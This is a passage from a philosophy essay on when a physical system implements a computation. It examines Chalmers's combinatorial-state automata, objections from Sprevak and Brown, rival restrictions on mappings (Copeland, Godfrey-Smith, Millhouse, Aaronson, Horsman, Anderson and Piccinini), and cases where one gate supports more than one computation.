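One could object that the notebook does not affect what the simple machine prints, and require a system's computational states to be causally relevant to what it does. Chalmers leaves this option open but has doubts about it, because the real prime-tester's calculations make no difference to what it prints either.

At this stage, functionalism differs only trivially from behaviourism. Two people who would always behave alike would also have to be mentally alike, provided that each carried a video camera to record inputs and had a dial in their pocket. Block's giant lookup table might also count as having a mind. The table can only supply answers for a finite time, but Chalmers notes that human lives are finite too.

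Chalmers also argues for the same conclusion without using notebooks. According to a theorem of computer science, any two automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler one that also has that behaviour. We find it by merging all the states that give the same outputs for every series of inputs. In the prime-tester that always prints 0, for example, all the states merge into one. Suppose that if a simple automaton is enough to produce a person's behaviour, any extra structure in the person's brain doesn't affect the mind. Then any two people who would always behave alike have the same mind. Chalmers concludes that functionalists must either give up this supposition or stop describing minds as finite-state automata, and he does the latter.

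### States with separate parts

Finite-state automata are too easy to implement, in Chalmers's view, because each of their states is a single label with no internal structure. A brain's state is a combination of the states of billions of neurons, and a computer's state is a combination of the contents of its memory cells. He therefore introduces the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list

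[S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]

Each item on the list can take a finite number of values. For each item, the table gives a rule for how its next value depends on the whole current list and any input. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each item, and a mapping from each region's physical states to that item's values. For every possible list and input, the corresponding physical states must cause the system to enter states that map to the correct next list and output.

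In a two-digit binary counter, for example, the right digit changes at every step, and the left digit changes only when the right digit is 1.

| Current state | Next state |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If we treat each pair of digits as a single label, this is a loop of four states. A clock hand that moves a quarter of a turn at each step implements it, with 12 o'clock for 00, 3 o'clock for 01, 6 o'clock for 10 and 9 o'clock for 11. Without a rule about separate regions, the hand would also implement the combinatorial-state automaton, because we could say that the left digit is 0 whenever the hand is at 12 or 3, and that the right digit is 0 whenever it is at 12 or 6. Chalmers uses a general version of this trick to show that, without such a rule, a combinatorial-state automaton is no harder to implement than a finite-state one.

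Under this rule, one hand isn't enough, because the two digits need different regions. If we use two hands that move together and read the left digit from one and the right digit from the other, they go through 00, 01, 10 and 11 correctly when both start at 12 o'clock. But if we turn the left hand to 6 and the right hand to 3, the digits are 1 and 1. The next state should be 00, but the left hand moves on to 9, which still stands for 1. The hands fail because the left hand's movement doesn't depend on the right hand's position, whereas a real counter has a mechanism that carries from the right digit to the left.

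Chalmers also uses a calculation to show how hard such automata are to implement. An automaton with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible overall states, and its table has a row for each. Each row specifies one next state from at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, so the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states fits every row is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He admits that nobody can prove that ordinary objects don't implement everything, since every proton might have an infinitely rich internal structure, but he thinks anyone who takes this seriously needs a remarkably strong argument.

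The calculation shows less than it seems to, because it gives the odds for physical states picked at random, while Putnam's method picks them to fit. The odds would be the same for an automaton with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states, no inputs and no separate parts, yet a clock and a big enough dial would implement it. So if combinatorial-state automata are safe from this kind of trick, the reason is their separate parts rather than the size of their tables.

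### Why the false versions explode

Chalmers then checks whether notebooks could defeat the new definition. Suppose an automaton has three parts, and each part keeps its own notebook. If the notebooks contain the strings *a*, *b* and *c*, and the input is *I*, then

[*a*, *b*, *c*] → [*aI*, *bI*, *cI*]

This fails for the same reason as the two clock hands. The first part always goes from *a* to *aI*, whatever the other two parts contain, although the table will almost certainly require its next value to depend on them. To fix this, each part has to copy the contents of all three notebooks:

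[*a*, *b*, *c*] → [*abcI*, *abcI*, *abcI*]

Now only one combination of old strings and input can produce each new string, so we can give the new string whatever label the table requires. But the strings become about three times as long at every step. After 100 steps, they are about 3¹⁰⁰ (5 × 10⁴⁷) times as long, and Chalmers remarks that the system would soon be larger than the known universe.

The same thing happens for any number of parts. If each of *n* parts can take *k* values at one step, each must be able to take *kⁿ* values at the next step and *k*^(*n*²) at the one after that. Storing one of *kᵐ* values takes space proportional to *m*, so the system grows by a factor of *n* at every step. With a billion parts, nine steps would multiply its size by 10⁸¹, more than the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chalmers concludes that any physically possible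 system that implements a complex automaton of this kind does so because its parts really interact in the right way.

This is his best argument against Putnam, but it depends on how many combinations of states we require a system to handle. After one step, all three notebooks contain the same string. From then on, each part could add the new input to its own notebook, and the system would grow very slowly. The parts have to keep copying one another only because the definition also covers cases in which somebody interferes and one notebook ends up with a different history from the others.

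That requirement seems fair for a computer's memory, since a designer may want the machine to handle any pattern of bits, but it may be too strict for a brain. If we could put one neuron into a condition typical of a child and its neighbours into conditions typical of an eighty-year-old, they might not work together properly. We wouldn't infer from this that neither the child nor the eighty-year-old had been running the right program. But if the definition covers only combinations that could arise in a system's normal life, notebooks of an ordinary size are enough to produce false implementations again.

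### Two gaps that Chalmers leaves open

Even on the strict reading, the exploding systems remain logically possible. Chalmers considers accepting them as real implementations because something so enormous might contain every computation, as Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Library of Babel contains every book. He decides against this because the systems seem to lack the right causal structure. A clause requiring a uniform mechanism behind each row of the table might exclude them, since a notebook system relies on a huge list of unrelated cases. But he doesn't know exactly how to formulate the clause and leaves it as a challenge for others.

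How much this gap matters depends on whether the right computation produces a mind by natural law or by logical necessity. If it does so only by natural law, a system that those laws rule out is no evidence about which things have minds. If it did so by logical necessity, the exploding system would have a mind too.

The other gap is that the rule about separate regions may exclude real computers. In a machine with virtual memory, the operating system moves data to wherever there is free space and tracks it with pointers, so a variable has no fixed region. Chalmers suggests either looking for a weaker kind of independence or saying that the machine implements a more complicated automaton, which includes the pointers and is mathematically related to the intended program. The second solution is attractive because it leaves the physical definition unchanged, but it requires a theory of when one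 automaton counts as running another.

### Sprevak's objections

Sprevak shows that other ways of storing data raise the same problem as pointers. Radio signals at different frequencies can carry different information through the same space at the same time. Some early computers stored data as pulses travelling through a tube of mercury, and identified each item by its delay rather than its location. A machine could use either method to store the parts of its state, so computing doesn't require a separate region for each part.

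He argues that they aren't sufficient either. We can divide a rock into adjacent regions. Each region is an open system, so by Putnam's method it goes through the states of any automaton we like. If we also treat whatever happens at the borders as inputs and outputs, the regions together go through the states of any combinatorial-state automaton.

Sprevak says that this construction can easily be made to satisfy the counterfactual condition too, but he doesn't explain how. This is hard because each region would have to respond differently to every combination of states in its neighbours, the same requirement that made Chalmers's notebooks grow explosively. Sprevak's objection therefore works against Chalmers's official definition only if we also relax the requirement about combinations.

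He is more convincing about what protects the definition. We can always turn a list of values into a single number, for instance by coding the counter's two digits *x* and *y* as 2ˣ × 3ʸ. The series 00, 01, 10, 11 becomes 1, 3, 2, 6, and the automaton has the same states and transitions. So writing states as lists doesn't protect the definition by itself. The protection comes from requiring the items to correspond to independent parts of the physical system, but nobody has said satisfactorily what "independent" means. It can't mean that we treat the parts as independent, because implementation would then depend on us.

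*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) provides some support for this diagnosis from research on neural networks. It discusses a result by Sutter and colleagues which implies that, under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if the mapping is unconstrained. The result applies to an account that is already causal, so requiring causes doesn't remove the need to restrict the mapping.

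Sprevak also doubts that Chalmers's theory covers every kind of computation. Chalmers proposes to translate other machines into combinatorial-state automata and apply his definition to the translation. For example, a Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Its translation is a long list that contains the state of the head and the symbol on each square. Sprevak accepts that the translation gives the same results but denies that it preserves the method. A Turing machine keeps its data on the tape and its control states in the head, while in the list both are items of the same sort. The head must also pass over every square between square 1 and square 15,000 to get from one to the other, but in a combinatorial-state automaton any item can depend directly on any other.

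We could add labels to the list to mark which items are data, and rules to restrict which items affect which. But Sprevak thinks that other kinds of machine would need different and incompatible additions, until the additions were specifying most of the computation. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, makes the related objection that these automata can perform any computation in a single step. Their rules allow each item to depend on the whole list in any way, so a single rule could turn a jumbled list of names into a sorted one. Brown also suggests that finite automata of this kind have trivial implementations when they lack inputs, which contradicts Chalmers's claim that their separate parts prevent this.

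These objections matter more for some purposes than for others. A cognitive scientist who wants to know whether the brain separates data from control needs a theory that can express the difference. Someone who only wants to exclude rocks from the things that compute may not need such a theory, because a rock lacks the required pattern of causes under any of these descriptions.

Another objection, from Sprevak, is that if implementation is a relation between a physical system and an abstract automaton, the automaton seems to have to exist, and many philosophers don't believe in abstract objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an alternative, on which the mathematics only describes a machine and we have to explain how a physical system can satisfy the description. This suits Chalmers's theory well, since he needs the physical system to have a certain causal pattern, which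 it can have whether or not a matching abstract object exists.

### Why causes might be enough for a mind

Even if a computation is a causal pattern, as Chalmers holds in his theory of implementation, he still needs a reason to think that the right pattern is enough for a mind. Digestion takes more than a causal pattern, and so does flying, since an aeroplane on the ground may keep the same pattern of interactions among its parts. Chalmers argues that the right pattern is enough for conscious experience.

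Chalmers argues that two systems with the same causal pattern have the same experiences, even if one consists of neurons and the other of silicon chips. If their experiences differed and we turned the first system into the second by replacing a few neurons at a time, some small replacement would have to make a noticeable difference to experience, say from red to blue. We could then install both versions of that small part side by side, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience from red to blue and back. But the causal pattern would stay the same, so the person would behave in the same way and never notice the change, which Chalmers finds absurd.

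The argument assumes that we would notice such a large change. Chalmers defines noticing by its causal role, so a change that preserves every causal role can't be noticed. Anyone who thinks experience depends on the physical material may reject that definition, or accept that we could fail to notice the change. The argument makes this position look strange but doesn't refute it.

### Observers and objective facts

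Chalmers replies to Searle that we can choose which automaton to talk about, but whether an object implements it is a causal fact that doesn't depend on us. An object usually implements several automata. The computer on Chalmers's desk, for example, was running a text editor and a clock program at the same time. Chalmers thinks Searle's wall almost certainly doesn't implement WordStar, because its states wouldn't have followed one another correctly in other circumstances.

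Chalmers applies the same idea to Searle's Chinese Room. The brain of the man following the rulebook implements one automaton, and the marks he manipulates on paper implement another. The marks have their own causal pattern, even though the man carries out each step, because different marks would have led to different later marks. Chalmers therefore expects two minds in the room, and he thinks the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the other mind fails to understand it. This reply depends on computational sufficiency, which Searle's example was meant to challenge.

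Searle can still object that an observer must assign the computational roles. But Chalmers's theory of mind depends on the claim that the right causal pattern is enough for a mind, and he could state that claim without the word "computation".

### Everything computes something

Chalmers accepts that every physical system implements at least one automaton, because anything implements an automaton with a single state. Most systems also implement one that alternates between two states. Philosophers call this position limited pancomputationalism, as opposed to unlimited pancomputationalism, the view that everything implements every computation. Shagrir, who criticises Chalmers on other grounds, agrees that very few physical systems would implement an automaton complex enough to be a mind.

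Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, defend limited pancomputationalism for all deterministic systems. They use a simple counterfactual account, on which a system computes a function *f* if there is a mapping *M* such that, for every possible input state *i*, the system would reliably end up in the state

M⁻¹(f(M(i)))

We translate the physical state into numbers *i*, apply a function *f*, and translate the result back into a physical state. For the solar system, let *i* be the positions, velocities and masses of the planets today, and let *f* be the laws of motion applied over a year. If something had put the planets in different places, they would have ended up where the laws required, so the solar system computes its own laws of motion. Campbell and Yang don't think it matters that nobody is strong enough to move the planets, because a laptop would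 still be a working laptop on a planet whose only intelligent inhabitants were ants too weak to press the keys.

Critics object that this turns computational explanation into ordinary causal explanation. Campbell and Yang welcome that, because they think explaining a mind by its computations *is* explaining it by its causes. Critics also object that nobody would ordinarily say that planets compute. Campbell and Yang reply that a theory of mind needs a technical notion of computation, which needn't match everyday speech or what people call a computer.

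Chalmers partly explains the everyday distinction. He suggests that a computer, unlike most things that implement a computation, must be programmable, meaning that we can make it run many different computations by changing its settings. This explains why a rock can't replace a laptop. It doesn't explain why a pocket calculator that only adds seems to compute while an orbiting planet doesn't.

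## Other restrictions on which mappings count

Chalmers's definition depends on what a system's separate parts would do in other circumstances. Other writers restrict the mapping more directly, with conditions on when someone writes it, which physical states it groups together, how long it is, how much work it takes to apply, and who uses it.

### Mappings written after the fact

Copeland objected that in Searle's wall example, the real computer had already done the computing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the general rule behind this objection, which he proposed in 1996, is that to describe a system computationally, we must first identify its physical states and how they change, and then assign computational states to them. We then let a computer work out the later descriptions without changing the mapping. Putnam reverses this order, choosing the automaton first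 and then fitting the labels to the rock's history.

The rule excludes Putnam's rock, since nobody can list in advance the maximal states that a rock will pass through tomorrow. It may not exclude the warming rock, because we could decide before sunrise that an even number of degrees above T stands for 0 and an odd number for 1. If the rock warms steadily, all four labels will be right.

Chalmers's clock and dial are a bigger problem for Copeland. A clock goes through its states in a known order, so we can label every cell of the grid before the clock starts. Copeland also imposes a counterfactual condition, but Chalmers designed the clock and dial to satisfy such a condition. Scheutz argues that Copeland's definition of implementation leads to a result like Searle's.

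It would also be odd if the date of a mapping affected what an object did. The Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device with bronze gears, lay on the seabed for about two thousand years before historians worked out that it predicted eclipses. The mapping they found would have worked on any day when someone turned the handle. Putnam's labels are written late because they are copied to fit a particular run, but their real fault is that they work only for that run.

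### Physical similarity

Godfrey-Smith, in *Triviality arguments against functionalism* (2009), proposes that physical states may stand for the same computational state only if they are physically similar. Voltages of 4.9 and 5.1 pass this test. T and T+2 fail it because T+1, which belongs to the other group, is more like each of them than they are like each other. Putnam's state *a*, which joins physical states from four separate minutes, fails too. Godfrey-Smith suggests that we could combine this similarity condition with causal ones like Chalmers's.

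But real machines sometimes group dissimilar states. Some chips that handle secret keys split each bit between two wires, so a thief who measures only one wire learns nothing about the bit.

| Wire 1 | Wire 2 | Bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 0 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 1 |

The two conditions that stand for 0 differ on both wires, while each differs on only one wire from either condition that stands for 1. Sorting the conditions by physical similarity would therefore group them wrongly, but the chip does store and use this bit.

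Godfrey-Smith could answer that the two conditions for 0 have similar effects, since the chip eventually gives the same result for both. But the cells that Chalmers labels P in his grid also have similar effects, because a Q cell always follows them. If similarity means physical resemblance, the similarity requirement excludes some real chips, and if it means similar effects, the requirement no longer excludes the clock and dial.

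### Simplicity

In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (2019), Millhouse proposes comparing rival mappings by their simplicity. His interpretations map physical states to the states of an abstract machine, and the machine's inputs to things we could do to the system. What the machine would do in other circumstances must also correspond to what the system would do. The best qualifying interpretation is roughly the one that needs the shortest program to turn a physical description of the system into a computational one.

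Suppose we want a rock to match 1,000 steps of an automaton with 1,024 states. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, it takes 10 bits to name a state. If we choose the labels arbitrarily, the list takes

1,000 × 10 = 10,000 bits

and a million steps would take ten million bits. A chip designer's rule about voltages is the same length for a million steps as for one.

However, Putnam copies his labels from the automaton's trace, so we can replace the list with an instruction to start the automaton, run it for *n* steps, and give the *n*th interval the resulting label. The instruction has to include the automaton's table, which takes at most 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 bits, and the starting state, which takes another 10. Its length is the same for any run. For 1,000 steps it is no shorter than the list, but for a million steps it is about a thousandth as long. So requiring a mapping of fixed length is not enough to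 distinguish a computer from a rock.

The rock's mapping differs from the chip designer's in that it contains the whole automaton. The chip designer can use the same rule about voltages whichever program the chip is running, because the program is in the chip, not in the mapping. It would therefore be better to compare the length of the mapping with the length of the program, and to be suspicious of any mapping that contains the program.

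Simplicity can't be the only consideration, since the simplest mapping sends every physical state to the single state of a one-state automaton. We have to balance simplicity against how much of the system's behaviour the automaton captures. A mapping's length also depends on the language in which we write it. Translating into another language adds only a fixed number of bits, so a length that keeps growing with the run in one language will keep growing in any other. But a language that already had our automaton built into it could leave the 10,250 bits out of the mapping's length.

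Another difficulty is that simplicity comes in degrees. Schweizer likes Millhouse's criterion as an objective way to compare descriptions, but regards it as a practical guide, not a test for real computation. Anyone using it to decide which systems have minds would have to say how many bits are too many, and it is hard to see what could justify a particular number.

### Whether the rock does any of the work

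A short mapping can still take a lot of computation to apply. We may have to run the automaton for a million steps to find the label that the instruction above gives the millionth interval. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson centres his reply to Putnam and Searle on this computation.

His example is a waterfall. The laws of physics take each of its possible initial states to a different final state. To have the waterfall compute a function that turns 1 into 3, 2 into 1, 3 into 4, and 4 into 2, we number four initial states in order and label the final state that each leads to with the function's answer.

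| Initial state | Its label | Final state | Its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1 | t₁ | 3 |
| s₂ | 2 | t₂ | 1 |
| s₃ | 3 | t₃ | 4 |
| s₄ | 4 | t₄ | 2 |

The waterfall now "computes" the function, and the same trick works for any number of states and any way of rearranging them. The numbers could stand for positions and moves in chess. But to write 3 on t₁, we already had to know that the answer for 1 is 3.

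Aaronson asks what would happen if we tried to use the waterfall to play chess. We would need an efficient way to turn a chess position into an initial state of the waterfall, and another to read a good move from the final state. Computer scientists call such a procedure a reduction from one problem to the other. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such reduction would solve the chess problem by itself. More precisely, he conjectures that for any chess program with access to the waterfall, there is another that plays equally well, needs similar time and memory, and does not use the waterfall.

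The same conjecture would be false of a good chess computer. We enter a position by pressing a few buttons and read the move from a screen. If we removed the computer and kept only the buttons and screen, we would have to find the moves ourselves.

One could object that Aaronson assumes his conclusion by requiring a "reasonable" way of writing down the waterfall's states, which rules out any that already includes the chess moves. He answers that every computational problem comes with assumptions about how we write the input and output. If we always wrote whole numbers as lists of their prime factors, factoring would be trivial, but nobody would think this made factoring easy in general.

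Complexity theorists meet the same difficulty when they identify the hardest problems in a class, which are those that every other problem in the class reduces to. For the class P, which contains the problems that computers can solve efficiently, this test fails if the reduction may use any efficient method. The reduction can then solve the problem being reduced directly, so every problem in P counts as a hardest problem. One remedy is to limit the reduction's working memory to an amount that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which is on the order of 20 bits for a million-bit input. Aaronson concludes that "this chess program is equivalent to that waterfall" has content only if we can show the equivalence by methods too weak to play chess or simulate waterfalls. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) adopts the same standard.

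This settles whether the waterfall is useful, but it is much less clear that it settles whether a computation, or a mind, exists there. Moravec thinks that practicality doesn't matter to the people in a simulation. Aaronson calls his criterion independent of observers, which is true in the sense that no user could do better than any other, but the criterion still concerns what a user could get out of the waterfall. He takes no position on the related question of whether a compact program could be conscious when an enormous lookup table with the same behaviour is not, though he finds the idea interesting.

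Encryption shows how a computation could still exist after it stops being useful to anyone. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it, and anyone with the key can read the result with little computation. Suppose such a computer is simulating a person when somebody destroys the only key. Nobody can now learn anything from the machine without breaking the encryption, which might take more work than running the simulation again. But it would be strange if destroying the key ended the simulated person's life.

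A defender of the test could say that a decoding that takes little computation still exists, even though nobody knows it. On this reading, the test concerns which mappings exist, not what anyone can do with them, so it could serve as a condition on implementation. The defender would then have to explain why the existence of such a decoding matters to someone who will never be decoded.

Even without such an explanation, the test damages the argument for minds in rocks. If we could make the match equally well without the waterfall, the match is no evidence about what the waterfall contains. Moravec's superfluous clock damaged his argument for the same reason.

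### Prediction and users

In *When does a physical system compute?* (2013), Horsman, Stepney and colleagues build usefulness into the definition of computing. Physicists use mathematics to predict what physical objects will do. On this view, computing is the reverse: someone uses a physical object to predict the result of an abstract process. For example, we can add 01 and 10 on paper and get 11. Or we can encode the numbers as voltages, let a circuit run, and translate the final voltages back into a number. The circuit is a computer only if the two methods reliably give the same answer, to within whatever error we can tolerate.

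They require four things before anyone can use an object as a computer:

1. a theory of the device that people have tested and have confidence in;
2. a way to encode data in the device's initial state and to decode its final state;
3. at least one basic physical operation that turns input states into output states;
4. agreement between the physical route and the abstract one in all the relevant cases.

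There must also be a "computational entity" that does the encoding and decoding. It needn't be conscious and could be another computer. But if a cat walks across a keyboard and happens to type a program for solving a differential equation, the cat is not using the computer to solve it.

These requirements rule out the claim that a stone calculated the gravitational constant by sitting on the floor. If we must see the stone's final state before we can decide which calculation it performed, we cannot use it to predict anything. The requirements also cast doubt on some more plausible examples. People often describe soap films as computing the shortest network that joins several points, but a film sometimes settles into a longer network, so anyone who relied on it would sometimes get wrong answers.

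Horsman and colleagues wanted to help scientists judge unusual devices, such as slime moulds and early quantum machines. Their definition is sensible for that purpose but poorly suited to a theory of mind. They accept that a machine is only potentially computing if nobody can decode its output, just as hieroglyphs communicated nothing for the centuries when no one could read them. In Moravec's story of the forgotten computer, the AI would then have stopped computing when the translating box was destroyed and started again when somebody built a new one, although its circuits did the same thing throughout. It is also unclear who the user of a brain is. Perhaps the rest of the body encodes and decodes, but a strict reading of the first requirement would still imply that no brain computed anything before there was a good theory of brains.

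### Robust mappings

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini offer a condition that needs no user in their 2024 book *The Physical Signature of Computation*. Their robust mapping account has three parts:

1. For every value of every variable in the computation, some part of the physical system must have states that map to it.
2. If *p*₁ maps to *s*₁ and *p*₂ maps to *s*₂, the physical change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ must map to the computational change from *s*₁ to *s*₂.
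3. Every physical state must tell us exactly as much about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to.

The warming rock, in which T and T+2 stand for 0, meets the first condition and seems to meet the second, but it fails the third. We can't tell from the automaton's state 0 alone whether this is the first or second 0 in the run, but we can tell from the temperature T+2 that it is the second. In a chip, by contrast, a voltage of 4.9 or 5.1 gives no clue about how long the program has been running.

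Kersten's (2026) review of the book, *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, explains that Anderson and Piccinini call a description "weak" if it fails only the condition about information, and "strong" if an agent can also use the system for computing. They argue that a construction modelled on Chalmers's gives only weak descriptions. His grid of clock and dial illustrates this, since each of the five cells that stand for P reveals how many times the clock has ticked, which P does not.

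The condition about information does little to restrict mappings if no computational state occurs twice. Take an automaton that goes through A, B, C and D and then stops, and map the rock's four temperatures to the four letters. Each temperature then carries exactly as much information as its letter. Any program that takes no input and eventually stops also never repeats an overall state, because if it did, it would go round the same loop for ever.

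The requirement about separate variables solves most of this problem. A single bit in a long program is 0 at many different moments. If a piece of the rock stands for that bit and never repeats a state, we can tell from its state which moment it is. As in Chalmers's account, trivial mappings are much harder to construct for a computation with many separate parts.

Anderson and Piccinini also need to say what counts as a physical state. A laptop warms up as it works, so a full description of one of its transistors, including the temperature, might reveal how long the program has been running. To avoid excluding the laptop, we have to ignore temperature and consider only voltage. But if we may ignore details of the rock too, we could describe it only by whether its temperature is an odd or even number of degrees above T. T and T+2 would then be the same physical state, and the rock would not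 be excluded either.

They answer that only some ways of dividing up a system's states are justified when describing it as a computer. This is plausible, since nothing in the physics of a warm rock depends on whether its temperature is an odd or even number of degrees. But it brings back something like the distinction between natural and unnatural states that Chalmers tried to avoid.

The account is not offered as a theory of consciousness. Kersten reports that Anderson and Piccinini think computation in the brain can help explain cognition, but consciousness probably depends on physical qualities that no computational description captures. Kersten finds their argument against functionalists on this point too quick. If Anderson and Piccinini are right about consciousness, even a perfect mapping would not show that a system feels anything.

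### Meaning and function

Semantic accounts add that only states that represent something can be computational states. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan, there is "no computation without representation". This rules out rocks if representation is objective and fairly rare. But if a state represents whatever it carries information about, the temperature of the warming rock represents how long the sun has been up. And if representation depends on how we choose to interpret things, then once again every rock can run every program. The mathematical theory of computation also makes no reference to meaning, and computers can process strings of letters that stand for nothing. Computational functionalists risk circularity as well, because many of them hoped to use computation to explain how thoughts have meaning.

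Mechanistic accounts, which Piccinini defended before he adopted the robust mapping account, require function instead of meaning. On these accounts, a computer is a mechanism whose parts have the job of processing signals according to rules that could also be implemented in other materials. A rock doesn't qualify because none of its parts has that job. Mechanistic accounts also have the advantage of explaining mistakes. If a faulty calculator shows 5 for 2 + 2, it has failed to do its job on a mechanistic account, whereas a purely causal account seems to imply that it has correctly computed some other mathematical function.

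In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, Maley argues against the requirement that other materials could follow the same rules. The computational theory of mind faces a different problem if functions come from design or natural selection. An exact copy of your brain that came together by accident would then have no functions and so would compute nothing. Anyone who thinks that minds depend on computation would have to conclude that the copy has no mind, even though its neurons fire just as yours do.

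### Doing without restrictions

Schweizer, who rejects computational sufficiency, thinks all these conditions belong to particular sciences and not to the definition of implementation. Someone who models a Coke machine as an automaton will insist that the inputs are real coins, the outputs are real cans, and the states between them match the machine's inner workings, because they want to explain how the machine sells drinks. The same person could describe a clock as a timekeeper, a collection of molecules or a doorstop, and none of these is the one true account of it.

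A scientist who treats the brain as a computer will likewise want a mapping that fits what neuroscientists know and predicts both what a person will say and which brain state will come next. Schweizer would reply "Yes, and so what?" to the objection that a bucket of water runs the same program under some other mapping.

He adds that the simple mapping account is stricter than critics suppose when they object that it counts everything as computing. Neuroscientists say, for example, that a system in the brain calculates the position of the eyes from their velocity by integration. They can match its inputs and outputs with those of the mathematical function. But unless they also specify the steps in between, the mapping is incomplete, because there is no algorithm to map the brain's intermediate states to. Some of the examples that people most readily accept as natural computation therefore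 don't yet meet the account's standard.

Curtis-Trudel thinks different restrictions suit different purposes. If an engineer wants to know why one chip needs fewer operations than another, it helps to group physical states by their causal roles. If two communities use identical devices to calculate with different systems of numerals, it may help to group states by what they represent. He sees no need to decide which grouping captures the true nature of computation. In *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism?*, a commentary on Anderson and Piccinini's book, he says that the "questions better left unasked" may include which systems compute and which don't.

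Anderson and Piccinini reply there that counting is a bad comparison. If someone arranges a thousand cat statues in the shape of a cat, we can count a thousand cat statues or one. Both answers are right, because each is the number of parts under a certain way of dividing the material. They argue that Putnam's labels, by contrast, give no information about how the rock is built or how it changes. Curtis-Trudel largely agrees that describing a rock this way is unilluminating, and denies only that an unilluminating description must be false.

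This disagreement matters little for laptops and rocks, since both sides would use the same descriptions in practice, but it matters a great deal if computational sufficiency is true. Whether a rock is in pain can't depend on which question a scientist is asking, so someone who accepts computational sufficiency can't adopt Curtis-Trudel's solution. Schweizer's solution is consistent only because he has given up computational sufficiency.

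### Four test cases

The table below applies each condition to four cases. It gives Copeland's rule without the counterfactual condition he adds to it. For the two rocks and the clock and dial, the question is whether the system runs an automaton whose states recur, such as the one that alternates between two states.

The last case is whether Block's giant lookup table runs the same program as the person whose replies it reproduces. Each entry depends on the whole conversation so far, as in Chalmers's notebook, so we can label every entry in advance with the state that the person's program would have reached. Aaronson reports the complaint that such a table could not fit in the observable universe, but we can still use it to work out what a condition on mappings implies.

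| Condition | Warming rock | Putnam's rock | Clock and dial | Giant lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels after the fact (Copeland) | Yes, if we choose odd and even before sunrise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Similar states only (Godfrey-Smith) | No | No | No, if similarity means physical resemblance | No, since unrelated entries share a label |
| Simple mapping that also covers other circumstances (Millhouse) | No, since the rock cools in the evening | No | Ranks low, since the mapping contains the automaton | Probably ranks low, since the mapping contains the program |
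| Less work with the object than without it (Aaronson) | No | No | No | No, though it does supply the replies |
| Prediction by a user (Horsman and colleagues) | No, since nobody encodes or decodes | No | No, since we must run the automaton to write the labels | No, though a user can predict the replies |
| Equal information (Anderson and Piccinini) | No | No | No | Probably not, since an entry reveals the whole conversation |
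| Representation (semantic accounts) | Only if carrying information is enough | Only if carrying information is enough | Only if carrying information is enough | Unclear, since the words have meanings but the entries may not |
| Function (mechanistic accounts) | No | No | No, unless someone built it for this | No, since no part has the job of carrying out the program's steps |
| No restriction (Schweizer, Curtis-Trudel) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

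## Whether the restrictions leave exactly one computation

Bishop and Nasuto's gate, whose output is high only when both inputs are high, computes AND if high means 1, and OR if high means 0. We can't use a condition about causes to choose between these readings, because the same transistors cause the same changes under both, and both correctly describe what the gate would do with all four combinations of inputs, including any it never receives. The other restrictions don't help much, since the two mappings are equally short, both group similar voltages, and we can write either down before switching the gate on.

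Functionalists needn't worry about this example, because it only gives one pattern two names. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir call this interpretative indeterminacy in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*. It also affects arithmetic. A device that adds 2 and 3 to get 5 also multiplies 4 by 8 to get 32, if we read each number *x* as 2ˣ. Slide rules multiply numbers this way, by adding lengths. A psychologist who wants to know whether part of a brain adds or multiplies must therefore find out what its states stand for, but the pattern of causes is the same in both cases.

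The same paper describes a more serious kind, functional indeterminacy, in which different ways of grouping a system's physical states produce different patterns.

### One gate with two patterns

Their example is a gate with three ranges of voltage. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows describe it completely.

| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | If only 7–10 counts as 1 | If 4–10 counts as 1 |
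|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10, 7–10 | 4–6 | 1, 1 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 7–10, 4–6 | 7–10 | 1, 0 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 7–10, 0–3 | 7–10 | 1, 0 gives 1 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 4–6, 4–6 | 4–6 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 4–6, 0–3 | 4–6 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 0–3, 0–3 | 0–3 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The third column is "exclusive or" and the fourth is OR. Renaming can't turn one into the other, yet both groupings put neighbouring voltages together, follow a short rule, and hold for every possible input.

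The gate's physics still rules out many computations. If we group 0–3 with 7–10, two inputs from that group sometimes produce a middle voltage and sometimes don't, so this grouping gives no consistent table. Even if we allow 0 and 1 to swap places, the gate fits only four of the sixteen possible tables for two inputs and one output.

One possible view is that the gate's real computation is the three-valued one, since it leaves nothing out. Papayannopoulos and colleagues attribute a view like this to some defenders of mechanistic accounts. Anderson and Piccinini's condition about equal information seems to support it, because an output of 0–3 volts gives more information about the inputs than the 0 of "exclusive or" does. But the view has an odd consequence for minds. Suppose a machine with two-valued gates has a mind because of its program, and an engineer replaces each gate with a three-valued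 one that preserves the original pattern under one grouping. If only the most detailed computation counts, the machine no longer runs the program that gave it a mind, even though every step of that program still takes place.

### Two minds in one machine

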